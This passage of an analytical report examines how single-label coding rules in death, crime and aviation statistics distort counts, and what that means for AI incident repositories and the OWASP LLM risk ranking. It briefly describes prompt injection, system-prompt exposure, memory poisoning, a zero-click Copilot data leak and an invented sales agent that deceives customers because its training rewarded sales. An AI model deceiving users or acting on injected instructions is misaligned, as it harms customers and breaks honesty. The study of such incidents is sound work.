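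The query for anaphylaxis goes further by looking for combinations. It puts the less specific terms into three groups, for breathing problems, skin reactions and circulation problems. A report counts as a possible case if it meets one of these conditions:

- It has a term that clearly indicates anaphylaxis.
- It has a breathing term and a skin term.
- It has a circulation term, plus either a breathing term or a skin term.

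A report that lists only hives doesn't qualify, since hives are common and usually harmless, but one that lists both hives and wheezing does. The query finds the second report because the coder recorded both symptoms. If the form had allowed only the most serious symptom, no query could have found the combination.

### Crime and the hierarchy rule

In 1930, the FBI began collecting monthly totals for seven types of crime from American police. Police compiled the totals by hand, which made it impractical to record every crime in detail. When one incident involved several crimes, the hierarchy rule required police to report only the most serious, ranked in this order: murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft) and motor vehicle theft. If someone killed a driver, took his wallet and stole his car, only the murder counted. The FBI later added arson and human trafficking,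 which police always reported, even when the incident included a more serious crime.

The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), accepts up to ten offences per incident. According to the FBI's *2025.0 NIBRS User Manual* (2025), it covers 71 specific crimes and records details of the victims, offenders and property. In the driver's case, it would record a murder, a robbery and a motor vehicle theft.

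The FBI measured the effect by applying the old rule to the new data. Its *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) gives the results by offence, and its *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015) does the same for 2014. The Office of Justice Programs' *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* summarises an earlier comparison that used data from 1991 to 1996. The last three columns show how much higher the count is under the new system.

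| Offence | Old rule, 2019 | New system, 2019 | Change, 2019 | Change, 2014 | Average change, 1991–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6,590 | 6,590 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rape | 62,657 | 64,041 | 2.2% | 0% | About 1% |
| Robbery | 92,365 | 92,934 | 0.6% | 0.6% | About 1% |
| Aggravated assault | 333,793 | 337,793 | 1.2% | 0.6% | About 1% |
| Burglary | 487,353 | 476,549 | −2.2% | 1.0% | −0.5% |
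| Larceny | 2,119,244 | 2,193,678 | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 304,800 | 318,516 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

As the counting model predicts, the rule left out no offences at the top of the hierarchy and the most at the bottom. But the effects were small, and the seven offences rank in the same order by number under both systems. This is partly because 88.4% of incidents in 2019 involved only one offence, and partly because many of the additional offences that police now record, such as drug and weapons violations, were never among the original seven.

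The burglary count fell in 2019 because the FBI had also changed what counts as one burglary. If a thief broke into 20 units at a storage facility, the old system counted 20 burglaries and the new one counts one. This more than cancelled any increase from dropping the hierarchy rule. When a repository changes several rules at once, the net change can hide the effect of each one.

The FBI attributes the 1,384 additional rapes in 2019 to incidents that also involved a murder. The data include 6,590 murders, so this would mean roughly one such rape for every five murders. That is hard to believe, given that the 2014 comparison found no effect. The increase probably comes from something else, such as a difference in how the two systems count sexual offences within the same incident.

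Allowing several offences didn't remove every precedence rule. The FBI explained in its 2015 report that an assault is always part of a robbery, so police count only the robbery when both occur together. Nor do they add a larceny to a burglary. These rules prevent one act from getting two labels merely because of how the law defines the offences. Without them, police could inflate the figures. The Bureau of Justice Statistics lists over-reporting and the recording of every possible offence among the reasons the two systems' counts differ.

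Many police forces were reluctant to switch because they feared that the public would mistake fuller counting for more crime and blame the police. Changing computer systems was also expensive. The number of agencies using the new system grew from 663 in 1991 to 8,497 in 2019, about half of those that report to the FBI. The FBI stopped accepting the old format in 2021, 30 years after it began collecting the new data.

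During this long transition, the FBI converted the new data back to the old format to keep the trends comparable. The Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Conversion of NIBRS Data to SRS* (2020) explains that the FBI usually used the hierarchy rule to take one offence from each incident. Switching systems therefore didn't make a city's crime appear to jump in the FBI's trend figures, and researchers could still get all the offences.

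### What carries over to AI incidents

The FBI's conversion is probably the easiest practice for AI repositories to copy. If a record has every label that applies, a computer can reduce it to one for a pie chart or a trend that matches older data. Recovering the other labels from a single-label record requires going back to the original reports. Aviation also records several categories for an event and then uses one principal category for charts.

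The small changes in crime figures are less relevant to AI incidents. In 2019, police recorded about 1.13 offences per incident, close to the 1.12 failure modes per incident that Li and colleagues found but far below the 2.14 mechanisms in the Agent Incident Registry. The categories in AI taxonomies often describe different steps in one chain of causes, such as a training reward, a flattering chatbot and a dependent user. This makes AI incidents more like deaths than crimes, so the 74% for diabetes may be a better warning than the 4.5% for stolen cars.

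The ICD's rule would be risky to copy, however, because it requires knowing how the chain of events began. A doctor can examine the patient, read the medical history and order tests. Someone coding an AI incident usually has only news stories and would often have to guess the underlying cause.

Aviation coders also have better evidence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst can phone the person who sent it to clarify what happened. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. For accidents, ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments* describes an expert group that uses final investigation reports to review the categories. The group has more than 40 members, including representatives of Boeing and Airbus. Boeing counted only 36 accidents involving large commercial jets in 2025, although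 the group also covers smaller planes. The AI Incident Database has far fewer people to code a much larger number of incidents.

In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) argue that incident taxonomies often rely too heavily on what people can observe, which oversimplifies the data and makes underlying factors harder to find. They consider the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) a good model for getting from observations to underlying factors. They also note that AI failures tend to be specific to a system and its context, whereas in older fields the same faulty part may cause trouble in many machines. A developer can change an AI system's data or retrain it between incidents, so a useful record of an AI incident needs to cover a longer period than a record of a plane crash usually does.

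Compulsory reporting only partly explains why these fields have better data. Governments require investigations of serious air accidents, but reporting to the ASRS is voluntary, and it still received 106,087 reports in 2023. The FBI's crime programme is also voluntary at the national level. The ASRS gets so many reports partly because it removes names and reporting brings some legal protection. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the US aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. An engineer who reports a failure at an AI company generally gets no comparable benefit.

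Even with good reporting, voluntary data can't show how common a problem is. Pilots may report only the incidents for which they want protection. Turri and Dzombak noted in 2022 that nobody had to disclose AI incidents. The EU and California have since passed laws requiring reports of some serious ones, but these cover a small part of what the public repositories collect.

Categories in the older fields change too. Aviation has added categories for medical emergencies and navigation errors, the ICD has changed editions, and the FBI has expanded its list of crimes. These fields cope by dating each change, coding some events under both sets of rules, or converting new data to the old format. AI categories will probably change faster, so these practices will be more valuable there.

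AI repositories can recode old events more easily than ASRS can. NASA destroys the original ASRS reports to protect the people who sent them, so later researchers have only the records that analysts prepared. The news articles behind most AI incidents stay public, and a language model can reread thousands of them and apply new coding rules.

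## Do labels change what institutions learn and do?

Labels affect what an institution does only if they change the counts, the counts change its priorities, and the priorities change its actions. The evidence that labels change counts is strong, because statisticians have coded the same deaths and crimes under two rules and compared the results. The evidence that counts change priorities is weaker and includes one well-documented AI case. The link between priorities and actions is the least certain. Accident researchers have found that investigators often fix the causes they name, but also tend to name causes they already know how to fix.

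### A priority list that uses incident counts

The well-documented case is OWASP's list of the ten most important security risks in software built on large language models. Organisations use it to decide which risks get a safeguard, a test or a line in an audit. In 2025, experts' votes determined the order. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Kyriakos Lambros and Steve Wilson, the 2026 list combines votes with incident counts. Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that produces the list, but their study is exploratory and isn't an official OWASP document.

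The project considered 20 candidate risks, and about 29 practitioners scored each one for importance. Separately, language models assigned each of the 6,639 incidents to at most one category. Of these incidents, 6,297 came from vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC, which also covers harms such as deepfakes.

The labels were much more accurate for some categories than for others. Precision was 93% for prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in what a model reads) and for supply chain weaknesses, but 13% for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text in a form that models can search. About seven in eight incidents given the vector database label didn't belong there.

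Some of these errors may have occurred because only one label was allowed. Precision was only 31% for hidden context exposure, in which someone gets a model to reveal instructions that users aren't supposed to see. Lambros and Wilson explain that many incidents involve both exposure and prompt injection, because attackers expose the hidden instructions to write a better injection. If a model labeled such an incident as exposure and the human reviewer labeled it as injection, the model's label counted as wrong even though both applied.

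A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three categories. It is misinformation because it misleads people, weaponised abuse because someone is using AI to attack others, and a cross-modal safety bypass because it works through video. The classifier could assign only one category, so the video added to that category's count but not to the other two. Lambros and Wilson adjusted the counts for precision and recall, but they acknowledge that this can't correct for overlapping categories.

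The table shows the five categories where the experts' ranking differed most from the ranking based on incidents. Ranks are out of 20, and ranges are 90% intervals.

| Category | Experts' rank | Incident rank | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | Defences stop many attacks, so fewer successes become public |
| Persistent memory poisoning (corrupting what an agent remembers) | 4 | 16 (6–20) | The threat is new |
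| MCP tool interface exploitation (attacking the link between a model and its tools) | 7 | 16 (6–20) | The threat is new |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | Many deepfake cases, and overlap with other categories |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 (3–15) | A broad definition, and overlap with other categories |

Overlapping labels are an obvious possible problem only for misinformation and weaponised abuse, and even there they may not be the main one. Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 incidents of weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 incidents in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from vulnerability databases, which don't normally list deepfakes. Either the category covers much more than they describe, or many of its labels are wrong.

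### How much the counts changed the list

Lambros and Wilson put the votes and the incident rates on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and combined them:

final score = 0.75 × expert score + 0.25 × incident score

If a different labelling rule raised a category's incident score by one standard deviation, its final score would rise as much as if its expert score had risen by a third of a standard deviation. Relabelling can therefore move a risk up or down, but it would have to change the incident counts a lot to outweigh a clear expert vote.

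Misinformation, for example, ranked second in the incident data, while experts ranked it 13th. The combined list put it in the lowest of three groups, with less than a 5% chance of making the top five. OWASP's August 2026 list seems to put it seventh, up from ninth in 2025. The study doesn't show how much of that rise came from the incident data.

The counts may have mattered more at the top of the ranking. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but in the combined scores, whether it or sensitive information disclosure comes first depends on how the evidence is combined. If coders had recorded both labels for incidents that involved hidden context exposure and prompt injection, the count for prompt injection would probably have been higher. Other counts would have risen too, so we can't tell whether this would have broken the tie.

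Other decisions had a larger effect than any label. For three of the ten risks, the incident data were too weak to use, so the vote alone determined their position. The project also kept all six new candidates off the published list. The list therefore omits persistent memory poisoning, which experts ranked fourth, but includes misinformation, which they ranked 13th, and relabelling the incidents could not have changed that.

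### Was the ranking really robust?

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the ranking is robust. Their main evidence is that the order they got from the classifier's labels closely matches the order they got from 1,200 incidents that a person had checked. They measured this with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of categories and d is the difference between a category's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result was 0.918, which for 20 categories corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.3 places. The two orders are therefore close, but individual categories can still differ by a few places.

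The correlation is good evidence that the classifier's mistakes didn't change the ranking much. It doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same if every applicable category counted, because the answer key also has only one final label per incident. If the classifier and the reviewer both filed political deepfakes under misinformation, both rankings would undercount the other categories in the same way.

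The researchers also tested four other language models, none of which beat the original classifier. That result has the same limitation, since they scored the answers against the same key. Three of the four models had also helped label the incidents, so their results were not an independent check.

The answer key shows signs of difficult choices. One reviewer, also a study author, labelled each incident from its text, then chose a final label after seeing the models' votes. The reviewer's initial label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed on only 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. If the 75% applies to all 1,200, the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer on at least 347 incidents.

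Some of those switches probably corrected mistakes. In others, both labels may have fit, and the reviewer may have seen no strong reason to keep the original. The key records the initial label, the models' consensus and the final label, but not whether the reviewer thought more than one was correct. Since the key is public, another reviewer could mark every category that applies to each of the same 1,200 incidents and recalculate the ranking to see whether requiring a single label changed it.

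### Who else uses incident counts?

Time magazine and the World Disasters Report, a Red Cross and Red Crescent publication, used the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker to describe trends in incidents. These uses don't show that the counts changed any institution's priorities. For that, we would need something like a budget or a work plan that cites the counts as a reason for the change.

Some evidence suggests that people want to use incident trends in this way. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety in companies, government, civil society and universities. Interviewees mentioned uses such as government research, advocacy, justifying spending on AI governance and updating the EU's code of practice. In a related survey of 44 people, 80% said they would apply the researchers' method for estimating trends, and 95% said they would use other people's results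 if the methods were sound. These figures probably overstate real use, since people can express interest in a new tool without committing to use it.

Researchers have also used labelled incidents to argue that others are neglecting certain risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention in their model documentation, the risks that researchers describe in the MIT repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. GPT-4o sorted the incidents into the seven MIT domains. The domains' shares add up to 100%, so each incident in effect gets one domain.

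| Domain | Share of incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Rao and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots" and urge researchers to focus more on malicious use and misinformation. That recommendation depends partly on how the model chose between overlapping domains.

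The model labelled the incidents, but people had labelled the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on those risks, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. When it didn't match, two of the domains it chose most often were malicious actors (32 risks) and misinformation (26 risks). Rao and colleagues point out that many of the mismatches weren't really errors, because the risks fitted several domains. But if the model made similar choices when an incident fitted several domains, it would have put more incidents in the two domains that the study then found researchers were neglecting.

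As a rough estimate, if the test covered all 967 risks in the repository, the 32 extra risks under malicious actors would make up about 3 points of the 5-point gap. For misinformation, the 26 extra risks would make up nearly 3 points of a 7-point gap. The net effect would be smaller if the model also missed risks that people had put in these domains, and it could be different for incidents. The finding about developers and malicious use is more secure because the model labelled both sides of that comparison and the gap is 18 points.

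### Do the causes people name become the things they fix?

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. Those causes then typically became specific problems to fix. On this account, a category missing from the manual will probably be missing from the remedies too.

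A taxonomy of AI incidents could have a similar effect, because coders use its categories to decide what to look for. However, a study of manuals mainly shows what investigators are supposed to do. When the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), they found many reasons why practice differs. In particular, many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", which are causes that already had a practical remedy.

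If investigators choose causes they can fix, the remedy shapes the label at least as much as the reverse. Pfeiffer and Carroll, in *Learning from safety events in healthcare*, develop a theory of how this happens. For example, a nurse might give a patient the wrong drug because two packages look alike. If the team investigating the error includes pharmacists who deal with the manufacturer, it may blame the packaging and ask for a new design. A team with less power is more likely to blame the nurse's training, because it can arrange more training. Pfeiffer and Carroll note that "lack of training" is a solution reworded as a cause.

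A study of investigation teams in Britain's National Health Service found that they concentrated on changes they could make instead of changes that were necessary. Something similar could easily happen in an AI company. If a safety team can change a chatbot's filters but not its training, it has a reason to describe a harmful reply as a filter failure. Letting the team add a second label for training failures might improve the company's statistics without changing what the team does.

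Pfeiffer and Carroll also describe Carroll's earlier idea of "root cause seduction", a tendency to think in simple chains of cause and effect and to avoid ambiguity, which leads people to focus narrowly on one cause. Carroll developed his ideas about learning from incidents partly through research on nuclear and chemical plants, including *Organizational Learning Activities in High‐hazard Industries* (1998). These plants have to learn from near misses because learning only from disasters would be too dangerous.

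The cause people pick also depends on what they consider normal. A Concorde once crashed after running over debris on a runway. Many people would call the debris the root cause, but Pfeiffer and Carroll explain that an expert who knows that debris is common and hard to avoid might look for another cause. Similarly, a coder who considers flattery normal for chatbots might attribute an incident to the user's over-reliance, while one who finds the flattery surprising might look for a fault in the training.

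### Three investigations of one death

Forms may not be the main reason people settle on narrow explanations. A death in a Swedish hospital suggests that investigators who write full reports don't always do much better. In October 2010, a heart patient was recovering in intensive care when the unit began to run short of beds. Doctors moved the patient to another intensive care unit, where a nurse found the patient lifeless during the night.

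Three bodies investigated. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The National Board of Health and Welfare, which supervised hospitals, took 24 months and wrote 18 pages. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which usually deals with events such as plane crashes, took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

In *One event, three investigations*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) coded every cause in the three reports by how close it was to the death in time and whether it arose in the department, elsewhere in the hospital or outside it. All three reports explained the death through departures from normal practice that were close to it in time and place, although the researchers had thought that bodies with different responsibilities might find different causes. An investigator who looked further away could have asked, for example, why the hospital's intensive care beds were so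 scarce.

This is only one event, but it suggests that we shouldn't expect too much from a better form. These investigators had months or years and could describe several causes in as much detail as they liked, but their shared idea of what a cause looks like still seems to have narrowed the results.

A thorough report may also fail to produce action. In *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries*, Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph (2002) studied 27 teams that investigated problems at three nuclear power plants. They coded the teams' reports and surveyed the team members and the managers who received the reports. Teams with more training and more varied work experience wrote better reports, but the reports only partly helped teams and managers reach a shared understanding and agree on a plan.

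Team members rated their reports more highly when they had found general lessons for the plant or safety barriers that had failed, whereas managers gave higher ratings when the corrective actions were stronger. A record that lists six contributing factors could therefore satisfy the investigators but be of little use to the manager who has to decide what to do next.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a label. Researchers could test it directly by giving similar teams the same incident reports with different labels, then comparing the teams' recommendations. If the recommendations were the same, the labels would matter mainly for statistics, but if they differed, we would have much better evidence that a primary label can cause people to miss a useful lesson even when they read the full report.

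### When the label hardly matters

Institutions often respond to an AI incident before anyone has labelled it. Four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Incident Database had no taxonomy labels for it. By then, OpenAI had published its plan, Alabama had opened an investigation and California had sued. They could judge the incident important without a count of similar ones.

A vivid case can also prompt a company to act even when its category is small. Human-computer interaction makes up only 3% of the MIT tracker's incidents, yet OpenAI announced stronger safety measures after Adam Raine's parents sued. If companies had set priorities by category size, they would have worked on fraud, the largest category, instead.

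Macrae argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that learning comes mainly from investigation. He sees an incident report as a prompt to find out more, and argues that analysing a database of reports doesn't produce learning by itself. He gives the example of an "orange wire". If someone finds that the wire is defective in one aircraft, the whole industry can check the same wire in every aircraft of that type. One report is enough if someone investigates it and has the power to act.

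Macrae argues that healthcare copied aviation's reporting systems but not the organisations that investigate incidents and make changes. Falls make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to a national system in England and Wales, or roughly 340,000 reports. A hospital probably learns very little from another report of a common kind of fall, however many labels the report has. Macrae suggests that repeated reports of the same kind of event are a sign that people report incidents well but learn badly from them.

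He is also sceptical of elaborate taxonomies, because most initial reports contain little information and asking for more can discourage people from reporting or lead them to guess. He still wants categories that help people find similar events, and he thinks specific reporting criteria can direct attention to important risks. A label can therefore influence learning before anyone counts the reports. For example, if a hospital asks staff to report missing equipment, they are more likely to notice it.

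People can also learn from many reports without relying on the labels. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, describes how a research group analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care and developed a method to identify lessons from them. Jiao and colleagues' recommendations for protecting children also drew on detailed case descriptions. But reading takes time, and someone has to choose which reports to read. If that person searches by primary label, they may miss relevant incidents filed under another label.

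Labels probably matter most for ordinary incidents that attract no lawsuit, post-mortem or national news. One case of an agent deleting someone's files is unlikely to change a company's plans, but 200 similar cases might. The pattern is harder to recognise if coders have divided the cases among user error, lack of robustness and misalignment.

### Are missing reports a bigger problem?

For some kinds of harm, missing reports distort incident data far more than labels do. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. They compared these estimates with matching records in the AI Incident Database.

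| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations that went badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Conversations in which users sought such support (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The database has one record for every few hundred thousand conversations that went badly. By comparison, the diabetes count is only about four times too small, even though its coding rule leaves out 74% of diabetes-related deaths. The estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33% while the number of records rose sixfold, so the trend in records might wrongly suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

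The estimates are rough, because Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave only a 59% probability to their main conclusion, that more people were exposed but each conversation was becoming safer. They put the chance that the data couldn't support any classification at 32%, and the chance that harm per conversation was rising at 10%.

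What counts as one incident can matter as much. Of the 12 records for 2025, six are about individual people, but others are broad and cover a whole platform. A language model estimated that the records covered 2 cases of harm in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Two broad records accounted for nearly all of that increase.

Assumptions about missing cases may also have affected the OWASP ranking more than labels did. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had not directly measured what share of the true cases in the AIAAIC data their classifier found, and they started by assuming it was about 1%. Under the simple correction for recall, that would multiply the count by about 100. The full model is more complicated, but a category's position could clearly depend on this assumption.

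These problems make it unwise to blame labels for every misleading chart, but better reporting wouldn't solve the labelling problem. If a new law doubled the number of reports without changing the mix of incidents, a rule that files every case involving both manipulation and misalignment under manipulation would still hide the same share of misalignment cases, and the number hidden would double.

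## What could replace a single label, and what would it cost?

For most repositories, the best replacement is to record every category that applies, code harm and cause separately, and pick a main category only when a chart needs one. Language models have made the extra labels easy to produce. Checking them is harder, because coders who can choose several labels disagree about how many to choose as well as which ones.

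### One incident under six designs

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI agent to sell contracts by chat. The company trained the agent on conversations that ended in a sale, gave it a weekly target and told it not to make false claims. Nobody at the company reads the transcripts. In one week, the agent falsely tells 40 customers that they can cancel at any time for free, and each later pays $100 to leave.

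At least four categories apply to this invented incident. The agent deceived people (manipulation), its training rewarded sales over the honesty the company had asked for (misalignment), customers lost money (financial loss), and nobody was checking (weak oversight). A coder who could assign only one label would have to leave out the others.

| Design | What the record contains | What remains unclear |
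|---|---|---|
| Primary label plus secondary ones | Primary: manipulation. Secondary: misalignment, financial loss, weak oversight | Whether "primary" means the worst, the earliest or the best documented |
| Separate axes, one value each | Harm: financial loss. Cause: misalignment. Actor: AI agent | That the agent deceived anyone, and that nobody was checking |
| Every label that applies | Manipulation, misalignment, financial loss, weak oversight | Which one mattered most |
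| Relevance scores from 0 to 3 | Manipulation 3, financial loss 3, misalignment 2, weak oversight 1, everything else 0 | Whether a 2 means a partial cause or an uncertain one |
| Fractional counting | 0.25 for each of the four categories | How many incidents involved each category, once someone has added up the fractions |
| A fresh question each time | The original reports, with no stored category. To the question "How many customers bought a contract after an AI agent misled them?", the answer is 40 | Anything that nobody has thought to ask |

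### Adding secondary labels

Adding secondary labels is the smallest change for a repository that already has a primary one. The old charts still work, and someone who searches for misalignment will find the sales agent even though its primary label is manipulation. The main drawback is the time coders spend looking for further categories. They may not look very hard, since most readers will see only the primary label in the chart.

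Which label becomes primary can also depend on when it was added. *The Agent Incident Registry* kept the curator's earlier labels in their original order, put labels from automatic rules after them, and treated the first label as primary. The compilers overrode this for only five records. A mechanism that the rules added later is therefore usually listed second or third, even if it mattered more.

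The same registry lists the minimum evidence required for each mechanism, which is a good defence against over-tagging (adding every label that seems vaguely related). For example, a coder can use "human-agent trust exploitation" only if a person relied on deceptive or incorrect output and acted on it. The sales agent's lie would qualify because customers signed contracts, but the label wouldn't apply if they had ignored it.

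### Separate axes for harm, cause and actor

With separate axes, a coder can record both that customers lost money and why. Axes can also settle arguments about whether something was a "real" incident. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. A paper about the attack called it a real-world exploit. *The Agent Incident Registry* coded the harm as demonstrated but not realised, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

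The sales agent case does not fit neatly into three axes. Manipulation was the agent's behaviour, rather than the loss customers suffered or the reason the agent behaved as it did, so it needs a fourth axis. And if the cause axis takes only one value, the coder still has to choose between the training and the lack of oversight.

Each axis also adds a field to fill in, and the information is often unavailable. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed. The agent's level of access to tools is unknown in all 487. The compilers rightly mark such fields as unknown instead of assuming that there was no safeguard, but this means any chart of how safeguards performed would cover only about a fifth of the records.

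Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, designed a detailed form for AI security incidents after calls with twelve experts. The European standards body ETSI has since chosen it as the basis for a reporting standard. The form describes the incident separately from the weakness the attacker exploited, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. Early reviewers complained that the form was bureaucratic and had fields for information that reporters didn't have or didn't want to share outside their company. The researchers reply that some organisations may need only part of it.

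### Every label that applies

A coder who can choose several labels may partly agree with another coder, so researchers need a way to give partial credit. Many use the Jaccard index. For two sets of labels A and B, it is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose one coder labels the sales agent with manipulation, misalignment and financial loss, and another chooses manipulation, financial loss and weak oversight. They share two of the four labels used, so J is 0.5. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no labels in common score 0.

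*When AI Fails, What's Next?* has the most detailed results. It sorts responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories, such as investigations, lawsuits and denials, and allows up to five per record. Two annotators separately labelled 300 records. They had 931 of 1,417 labels in common, for a pooled Jaccard index of 0.66, but chose identical sets for only 81 records (27%). The full dataset was labelled by GPT-5-mini, whose labels matched each annotator's more closely (0.76 and 0.81) than the annotators' labels matched each other.

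Part of the human disagreement came from how many labels each person used. One annotator used 1,083 labels and the other 1,265, on the same records and with the same instructions. We can derive these totals from the study's figures for all three pairs of coders, because the number of labels two coders shared plus the number used by at least one of them equals the sum of their totals. If the second annotator took over from the first, the number of labels would rise by 17% without any change in the incidents. A repository that allows several labels should therefore publish the average number per record each year, so that readers can spot such drift.

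*RiskNet* tests the approach on the MIT domains. Two experts reviewed a language model's labels for 2,285 incidents and agreed with a kappa of 0.74, but they would probably have agreed less if they hadn't both started from the model's labels. *RiskNet* also reports only one kappa, which covers causes and risk levels as well as domains, so we don't know how well the experts agreed on domains alone.

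The researchers then trained models on most of these incidents and tested them on the rest. They scored the domains with micro-F1, which pools the labels from every incident:

F1 = 2 × matching labels ÷ (model's labels + experts' labels)

The best model had an F1 score of 0.67. To compare this with the response study, we can convert it to a pooled Jaccard index with J = F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which gives 0.50. This means that half of the labels chosen by the model or the experts were chosen by both. The same model was right on 84% of its yes-or-no decisions about domains, but it made seven such decisions per incident, so it averaged about one mistake per incident.

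Models that received instructions but no special training did far worse on subdomains, with a micro-F1 of about 0.10 at best. Newer models may well do better. Bieringer and colleagues also got poor results from ChatGPT, whose labels had a Jaccard index of about 0.55 with those of human coders. Three of the researchers averaged 0.71 with each other on five incidents. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background. The team concluded that language models should only assist people. GPT-5-mini may have scored better in the response study partly because its task was easier, since it worked from short lists of actions instead of full reports.

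A category's share of labels can be very different from its share of records. In the response study's records from the AI Incident Database, "incident investigation" makes up 11% of the labels but appears in 43% of the records. People usually want the second figure, but a chart of such figures needs a note explaining why its bars add up to more than 100%.

Adding categories can also make years hard to compare. The researchers started from an existing list of 23 subcategories and added nine, including court action, compensation and denial. The new subcategories account for 37% to 42% of the labels in each of the three repositories they studied. If a repository made the same change halfway through its history without recoding its old records, lawsuits over AI would seem to have begun that year. Sidhu and colleagues regard this as an open problem because a taxonomy has to keep changing with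 the technology.

A new category can also split an old one. The original list included emergency shutdowns under incident response. The new list has separate labels for the shutdown and for coordinating the response, so an event that used to get one label can now get two.

Coding with several labels still requires rules. The researchers wrote some to settle which labels go together. Court-ordered damages, for instance, count as both court action and compensation. But under their rule a regulator's fine counts only as legal action, while in their worked example it also gets a financial label. They also left these rules out of the instructions given to the model and the annotators. There might have been less disagreement if everyone had worked from the same consistent rules.

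### Relevance scores and fractions

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested relevance scores for its seven domains. These would show when a choice of label was close. If misalignment scores 2 and manipulation 3, a reader can see that misalignment was a serious candidate. Readers could also set their own threshold for applying a label. A threshold of 3 would give the sales agent two labels, and a threshold of 2 would give it three.

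Producing the scores wouldn't take much extra work. Giudici and colleagues describe a tracker that already records 30 severity ratings per incident, so even scoring all 24 subdomains would less than double the number of ratings. Getting useful scores would be harder. The MIT team warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow band of the scale, and if almost every domain gets a 2, the scores don't show which domains matter most to an incident. People may not do much better, since the pilot's two reviewers agreed only weakly on the similar task of rating severity.

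The choice of threshold can also decide the result. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to rate 171 workplace tasks against each of 286 incidents, from 0 for a task the report didn't mention to 3 for one that was exposed to AI and involved in the incident. The researchers kept only the 3s for accuracy, then dropped 78 tasks that appeared in no incident. A lower threshold might have kept some of these tasks, but probably with more false matches. A repository that publishes all its scores would let other people try a different threshold.

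The probabilities that a model assigns to each label as it writes its answer might be simpler to use than the ratings, but they may be misleading. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models listing several labels tend to suppress all but one at each step, so a low probability may only mean that the model was about to write a different label first. Larger models ranked the labels better but concentrated their probability on fewer of them, and fine-tuning made the suppression stronger. The study covered subjective classification tasks, not AI incidents, but its result is a reason to have the model consider each category separately.

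A relevance score can also mix up how important a cause was with how certain the coder is about it. The sales agent's 2 for misalignment could mean that training was certainly a minor cause or that it was possibly the main one. Rating importance and certainty separately would fix this but double the number of ratings. Averaging the scores would also need a good reason, because a 2 isn't necessarily twice as relevant as a 1.

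Fractional counting takes almost no extra work once each record has all its labels, because a computer can do the division. But it has the same weakness as in death statistics, which is that each label counts for less when another is added. If investigators found that a fifth category applied to the sales agent, manipulation's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, even though the agent had deceived just as many people.

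### A fresh question each time

Mengesha and colleagues avoid stored categories altogether. Under their method, called SORT, an analyst writes a question with four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over

In the self-harm example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

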